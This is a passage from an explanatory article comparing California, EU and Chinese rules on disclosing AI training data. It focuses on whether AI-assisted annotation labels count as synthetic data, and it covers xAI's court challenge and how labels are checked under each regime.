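Johnston thinks the posting falls short of the law in other ways. It gives the size of the datasets as "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. It refers readers to each model's system card for the dates when Anthropic collected its public data, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. Johnston still thinks the posting may be the best of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

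Johnston also argues that Claude wrote the document. The detector Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated, and Johnston infers a 99.99% chance that this is right from Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The conclusion is plausible, but the inference is mistaken because the chance also depends on how common AI-written documents of this kind are. The file's title begins "[DRAFT] ACP", which Johnston guesses could refer to a protocol for AI agents. Lawyers often use "ACP" for "attorney–client privileged", so a lawyer may well have worked on the draft. Anthropic is responsible for the posting's accuracy, whoever drafted it.

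xAI's posting names similarly broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The evidence on Google is thin. In mid-January 2026, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the OpenAI and Anthropic postings, reported that other developers had published nothing. But xAI had posted its summary by then, so Goodwin could have missed one from Google too.

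### xAI's court challenge

xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes one of its questions: can a developer name "the Internet" as a source, or must it list individual websites? A lab could raise the same question about "human trainers" and the names of its data vendors.

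On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the decision at length. Bernal treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A state can compel such speech if the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal gave the example of a user who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data before relying on it.

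The ruling was only a partial win for the state. Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free-speech claim and said that evidence might yet show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The postings so far could support that argument, because someone choosing a chatbot for medical questions learns almost nothing from the statement that its developer used human trainers and synthetic data. California could reply that this is a reason to demand better summaries.

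Bernal also put off deciding how "training" data differs from "development" data, so developers still don't know how the law treats reward-model ratings. The trade-secret claim failed at this stage because it was too abstract, according to PPC Land's report on the ruling.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That concern is more serious for expert labels, such as tax rubrics, than for web pages. California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

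The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer about the limits of the state's power to demand information. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

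### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation for regulators. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

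The European Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since August 2, 2026. The maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €10 billion in sales, that is €300 million.

The public summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. It covers every stage of training, including the later stages that use annotators' labels. Its section on synthetic data covers data that the provider generated with AI, or had generated on its behalf, and the models involved. This is more informative than California's yes-or-no disclosure, because a lab that already uses synthetic data still has to identify the models. But the template lets providers describe much of their private data in general terms, so a reader may not learn which vendor supplied the labels.

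The technical documentation is more detailed than the summary, but it isn't public. It must cover where the training data came from and how the provider obtained, selected, and cleaned or filtered it. Providers give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare it unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

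A voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, includes a form for the documentation. On it, the provider describes, among other things, its methods and resources for annotating data and the models it used to generate synthetic data. A lab that gave its annotators a tool like CriticGPT could hardly describe its annotation methods fully without mentioning the tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't contain the form, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't use the form still have to produce the documentation.

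The lab in the deposit example would truthfully describe its annotators, its vendor and its ban on chatbots, but the description would still mislead the regulator about how the annotator chose +2. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and a lab deceived by an annotator hasn't broken them intentionally. Negligence is harder to rule out, because after three years of published evidence that annotators use chatbots, a lab that never checked for copied labels would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen them.

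### Whether an AI-assisted label is synthetic data

The AI Act uses the term "synthetic data" without defining it, so it is unclear whether the term covers labels that a model proposed and a person submitted. The lack of a definition matters little for the UltraFeedback ratings, which are synthetic because GPT-4 made all of them, or for a rating that a pharmacist gives before seeing any AI output, which is not synthetic.

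When Meta named its SAM 3 datasets, it used "SYN" only for the one whose outlines no person had checked. This approach treats a machine's label as an ordinary one once a person has approved it. The MIT experiment is a good reason to reject this approach, because GPT-4's suggestions changed which labels people approved.

It makes more sense to ask who supplied the label's content. If a model chose the answer and a person accepted it unchanged, the label reflects the model's judgment, and a reader of the summary would want to know which model. If the person changed the answer, both contributed, and a provider could report the two groups separately. However, this approach counts a +2 as synthetic even if the expert who accepted it would have chosen it anyway, and only a first rating made without AI could show that.

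The copied rating is synthetic under this test, so the lab's summary is incomplete without ChatGPT. The lab has a reasonable defense, because the template covers only data generated by the provider or on its behalf. An annotator works on the lab's behalf when comparing the answers, but arguably not when using a chatbot that the project forbids. The lab would have no such defense if it had supplied the chatbot.

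### Labeling rules for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act is stricter about systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. If a company trains a hiring tool on annotators' ratings of résumés, Article 10 requires suitable procedures for preparing that data, explicitly including annotation and labeling. The data must be relevant, representative enough and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The company must also document its labeling procedures.

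These rules cover the quality of the labels as well as their disclosure. If an annotator copied ChatGPT's ratings of the résumés, and ChatGPT preferred applicants who wrote like native speakers, the company would be responsible for looking for that bias, whatever its source. The company could fail in that duty even if it never learned about the copying.

Companies don't have to comply yet. The 2026 amendments to the Act moved the deadline for most of these systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and set a deadline of August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The maximum fine for providers is again 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

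### China's rules on annotation

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They have been in force since August 15, 2023. Under Article 8, a provider that labels data while developing its system must:

- write clear, specific and workable labeling rules;
- assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy;
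- train its annotators and supervise their work.

These duties are binding, but the disclosure goes to the government, and the public doesn't get a summary. Article 19 requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, size and type of its training data and its labeling rules. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the documents it submits include its labeling rules.

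The Measures set no fine of their own for poor labeling. Authorities can apply penalties from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't cover the violation, authorities can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

A more detailed national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers the security of annotation tools, labeling rules, annotators and checks on finished labels. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding by itself, but a law or contract can require a company to follow it. A regulator might also use it to judge whether a provider's annotator training and sample checks were adequate under the Measures, which would give companies a practical reason to comply.

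The committee behind China's cybersecurity standards had already published detailed annotation requirements in TC260-003, a February 2024 document. Under that document, companies should train and test annotators before they start, retest them regularly and suspend those who no longer qualify. Labeling and reviewing should be separate roles, and nobody should do both on the same task. People should check a sample from every batch of ordinary labels, and a reviewer should approve every label meant to make the model's answers safer.

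TC260-003 also tells companies to give annotators enough time for each task. Time pressure is one reason annotators turn to chatbots, so this could reduce copying more than another check on the finished work would.

Sample checks can miss a copied rating. Suppose an annotator copied 200 ratings from ChatGPT, 10 of them wrong, and reviewers recognize every wrong rating they see. If they check a random 10%, they have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the 10. If they do, they would know that the annotator had made a mistake, but not that it came from ChatGPT. The 190 correct copies would pass review, and none of the requirements described here makes annotators disclose that they used AI.

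### What depends on the developer's knowledge

The table compares the main duties that are now in force:

| | California | EU, general-purpose models | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act | Developers of public generative AI | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of public generative AI |
| Who gets the information | The public | The public gets a summary, regulators get more | Regulators |
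| What it covers about labels | The types used | Data sources, selection and processing | Labeling rules |
| Must the developer check labels? | No | Not expressly | Yes, a sample |
| Maximum penalty | Unclear | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws |

California's law relies most on what the developer already knows. AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a developer to investigate its data before posting, and Johnston doubts that Anthropic learned anything about its own data by writing its summary. A lab that had never checked for copying could answer all 12 topics in good faith. If it checked and deleted the suspect ratings, it would have more to disclose, because it would have to say that it had cleaned the data and why.

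The EU's rules for general-purpose models come closer to requiring a check, because a provider can be found negligent, but nobody yet knows how much checking the Commission will expect. Of the three, only China now requires providers of general chatbots to check their labels. That check is only for accuracy, so a correct rating that an annotator copied from ChatGPT would pass.

### Whether data vendors have duties of their own

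AB 2013 places no duty on a company that only sells labels, since it doesn't build or modify an AI system for the public. The law can apply to a small business that buys labels to fine-tune someone else's model. Goodwin advises companies that materially modify third-party models to check whether the law covers them. The buyer might have to describe the sources of its labels, even though the vendor knows far more about them and doesn't have to publish anything.

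China's Measures also put the duties on the provider, even if a vendor employs the annotators. A vendor can follow GB/T 45674-2025 voluntarily, and a lab can require this by contract.

The EU comes closest to regulating vendors directly, but only for high-risk systems. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for such a system to sign a written agreement with the provider, specifying the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Labeling résumés for a hiring tool is arguably such a service, although the article doesn't mention annotation. If it is, the vendor might have to tell the provider which AI tools its annotators were allowed to use and how it checked for unapproved ones. The vendor could disclose only what it knew, and the article won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.
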